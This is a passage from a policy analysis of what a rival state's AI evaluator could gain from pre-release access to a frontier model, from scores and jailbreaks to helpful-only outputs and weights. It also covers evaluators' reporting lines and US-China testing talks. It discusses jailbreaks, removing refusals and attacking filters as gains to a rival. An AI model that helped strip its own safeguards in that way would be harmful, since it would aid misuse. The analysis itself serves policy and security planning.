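| What the rival gains | Early scores, answers and jailbreaks (E) | Answers on dangerous subjects, and reasoning to train on (E) | A model adapted to its own tasks, and answers from it (E) | The whole model, with no outside supervision (E) |
| How long it stays useful | Mostly until launch (J) | Until the rival's own models do as well (J) | Mostly until the account closes (J) | Until the rival can build or download an equal (J) |
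| What the rival needs to exploit it | Skilled hackers, or a strong model to train (E) | A strong model to train, and chips (E) | Good training examples (E) | Engineers and about 16 or more AI chips (J) |
| Would release give the same? | Almost all of it (E) | Only where jailbreaks work well (J) | Only if the developer sells fine-tuning (E) | No, if the model stays closed (E) |

None of this evidence comes from a rival state's evaluator. The entries on distillation are based on experiments such as *s1* and DeepSeek's training of smaller models, and the entries on weights are based partly on what people have done with downloadable models. The chip figure is a calculation for a hypothetical model with a trillion weights.

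Every entry on how long the help lasts is a judgement, because nobody has published a study tracking a rival's gain over time. The entries describe when most of the advantage ends, but some of it, such as skill in attacking the company's filters, may last longer.

Deeper access doesn't always help a rival state more. A helpful-only model with raw reasoning is probably more useful to a rival than permission to fine-tune a model whose safeguards stay on. A developer that allows black-box access to the helpful-only model but refuses fine-tuning may be refusing the less dangerous form of access. The comparison would change if the evaluator could use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals.

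The weights would still help a rival state most in nearly every case, because they would give it everything in the other columns except the developer's own scaffold, filters and documents.

A developer can share documents about its training recipe with a tester at any level of access, so the recipe doesn't fit into any of the columns. A tester who can only send prompts but has read how the company made its training data could help a rival's developers more than one who can fine-tune the model.

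### Three cases

The value of each kind of access depends on the rival's position and the developer's plans. Suppose a rival's evaluator gets access one month before the planned launch. In the first two cases below, the rival's developers are six months behind, so they would match the tested model about seven months after the test begins. In the third, they are one month behind and would match it after two months. The table gives W for each case, ignoring espionage and assuming that no other developer releases an equal model first.

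| What the evaluator obtains | Six months behind, launch in a month | Six months behind, model withheld | One month behind, launch in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and ordinary answers | 1 month | 7 months | 1 month |
| Helpful-only answers and raw chain of thought | 7 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| Use of a fine-tuned model, with the account closed after a month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
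| Copy of the weights | 7 months | 7 months | 2 months |

#### A rival months behind, with a launch close

If the model is about to go on sale, ordinary black-box access gives the rival only a short head start. The rival's developers could begin training on the model's answers a month early, and its hackers could prepare attacks for launch day. After launch, both could use ordinary accounts.

The developer's main decision in this case is therefore whether to provide the raw chain of thought and a helpful-only version, which has the safeguards off. Withholding both would remove most of the help to the rival that lasts beyond the launch. It would also make the test worse, but the developer might accept that if its own government's institute was already testing the helpful-only version.

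The weights would give the rival state seven months with a better model than its own developers could build. It could use the model for hacking without the original developer's filters or logs, so the weights would be the most damaging thing to hand over, even though customers would soon be able to use the same model.

#### The same rival, with the model withheld

If the developer decides not to sell the model, two entries in the comparison of access levels change. Ordinary black-box access stays useful until the rival's own models catch up, and release no longer provides the same access. A tester with an ordinary account could try the model on its country's software, collect answers for training and study the model's behaviour, while the rival's developers could do none of this.

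But seven months is close to an upper limit, because another company may release a similar model sooner, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. After that release, a rival state whose evaluator had tested Mythos Preview would have had little advantage from the model's ordinary answers, though helpful-only answers would have stayed useful for longer.

Without such a competitor, the period could exceed seven months. If IAPS is right that Chinese developers will not match Mythos Preview until February 2027, a Chinese institute with access to it in April 2026 would have had a model of that capability ten months before they did.

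A fine-tuned model would still be available for only a month in this case, but that month would be more useful because the rival could use the model on problems that no model on the market could solve. The developer would have to watch for work unrelated to the test, which is harder to recognise when the agreed test is to find flaws in real software.

The scores would lose their value sooner than the answers if somebody published them, as AISI did with its results for Mythos Preview.

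#### A rival near parity

If the rival is only a month behind, most of the help would not last long. A copy of the weights would be better than the rival's own best model for about two months. A jailbreak would also matter less, because the rival's hackers could use a helpful-only version of their own country's model instead.

But the rival would be able to use the results, because it would already have strong models to train, engineers who understood the methods, and probably enough chips to act on a training recipe. A small improvement could put it in the lead, so documents might be more sensitive in this case than in the other two. News of the launch date would also matter more, because a month's notice would be as long as the rival's entire lag.

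Models that are equal overall can also differ by subject. A country's model might match its competitor's in mathematics but trail it on long hacking tasks. The country's developers could use transcripts of the competitor's model attempting those tasks to work on that weakness, and the gain could last longer than the overall lag suggests.

An exchange of access would be fairest between states with similarly capable models, because each side's evaluators could learn things of similar value. If one side were six months behind, it would receive much more than it gave. The leading side might still agree, to find out how dangerous its rival's models were, but it would have to give away more to get that information.

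### Who the evaluator reports to

The comparisons above assume that whatever the evaluator learns reaches people who can use it. A small technical team might work under rules that prevent this, such as keeping transcripts on machines with no outside connection, reporting flaws only to the developer, and giving its government only scores and a short assessment of the danger. The rival's companies would then gain very little from a helpful-only test, unless somebody broke the rules. A team required or allowed to brief other agencies could pass them everything it could save.

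A leak would matter least if the evaluator had only ordinary black-box access shortly before launch, since even a complete leak would help a rival state for only about a month. It would matter most if the evaluator had helpful-only transcripts and weights, which could help for much longer. The developer can't check from outside whether the team is following its rules, and those rules could change. An institute that promised discretion when it received the material might later get an order to hand it over. A cautious developer would therefore judge the risk by what the institute holds as well as what it has promised.

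Existing institutes fall between the two types. AISI shares information internally on a need-to-know basis, but it works closely with Britain's security agencies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to lead national security assessments of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's official duties also include looking for backdoors and other security flaws in adversaries' AI systems, as Hurel and colleagues note. If CAISI asked a Chinese developer for access, the developer would have good reason to expect the results to reach other parts of the US government.

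Governments have doubts about evaluators' loyalties too. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days. Tom's Hardware reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. If giving up his shares didn't reassure officials about their own appointee, a rival state's promise to keep secrets would probably reassure them even less.

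### Chinese evaluators and American models

As of 21 November 2026, no public report showed that a Chinese evaluator had received pre-release access to an American frontier model. The closest known case was in April, at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. La Nación reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic officials there to give Beijing access to Mythos, and that Anthropic refused.

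The request was not an official demand from the Chinese government, though such meetings often prepare the way for formal diplomacy. It alarmed National Security Council officials, and some in the administration took it as another sign that Beijing would try every available route to the model. The account comes from people briefed on the conversations, and it doesn't show whether the think tank proposed a safety evaluation or what kind of access it wanted.

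Chinese officials later questioned why Anthropic was denying the country access for normal purposes, and worried that somebody might use Mythos to attack China, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. A country with that fear could want the model for defence, to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does. But it could use the same access to look for flaws in other countries' systems, so a defensive motive wouldn't remove an American developer's concern.

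The distrust is mutual. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that China worries about American AI companies collecting customers' data and sharing it with the US government or military. A Chinese institute that tested a model on an American company's servers would have the same worry about the questions it sent.

#### Permission from Washington

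An American developer might not be free to invite a Chinese institute. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access and two weeks later, on 26 June 2026, allowed it to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the administration doesn't give approvals for private companies' releases.

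Whichever account is right, officials would probably resist a request from China, since they briefly tried to make even Britain's testers wait. According to Kelly, one reason they gave was that the developers were American companies. Britain soon regained its access, but it could support its case with a close security relationship and a well-regarded institute.

#### What analysts say about China's testers

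China doesn't have a close equivalent of AISI. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the Chinese state has no specialised central body for AI safety. Several agencies share the oversight, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, while many of the best experts work at private research institutes that have no authority to demand access to companies' models.

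These institutes' independence from companies' models at home is little evidence of how they would treat a foreign one, though they may resemble the small technical team described above. The commentary argues that assessing frontier models requires coordination among all the relevant parts of government, including the security services. If China organised its tests that way, findings about an American model could reach those services too. But the commentary is about oversight of Chinese models, and no named analyst appears to have established whether a Chinese evaluator would have to pass on a foreign developer's secrets.

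China has experience checking models before release. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that in 2023 companies delayed releases by three to six months while regulators worked out their first rules and approvals. Companies now run a long series of tests and submit the results. Most of the effort goes into political and social content, to make sure models comply with China's censorship.

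Sheehan thinks this system would help Beijing respond smoothly to models with dangerous hacking skills. It also means that much of the existing practice is testing for political content, which would reveal little about an American model's most sensitive abilities. Such a test needs neither a helpful-only model nor answers about weapons. The developer might object to it for other reasons, including its purpose.

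#### The talks in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss testing but have not announced any access to models. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

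Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterward the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

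An exchange of best practices wouldn't require either country to share an unreleased model, because Chinese and American testers could compare their methods on public ones.
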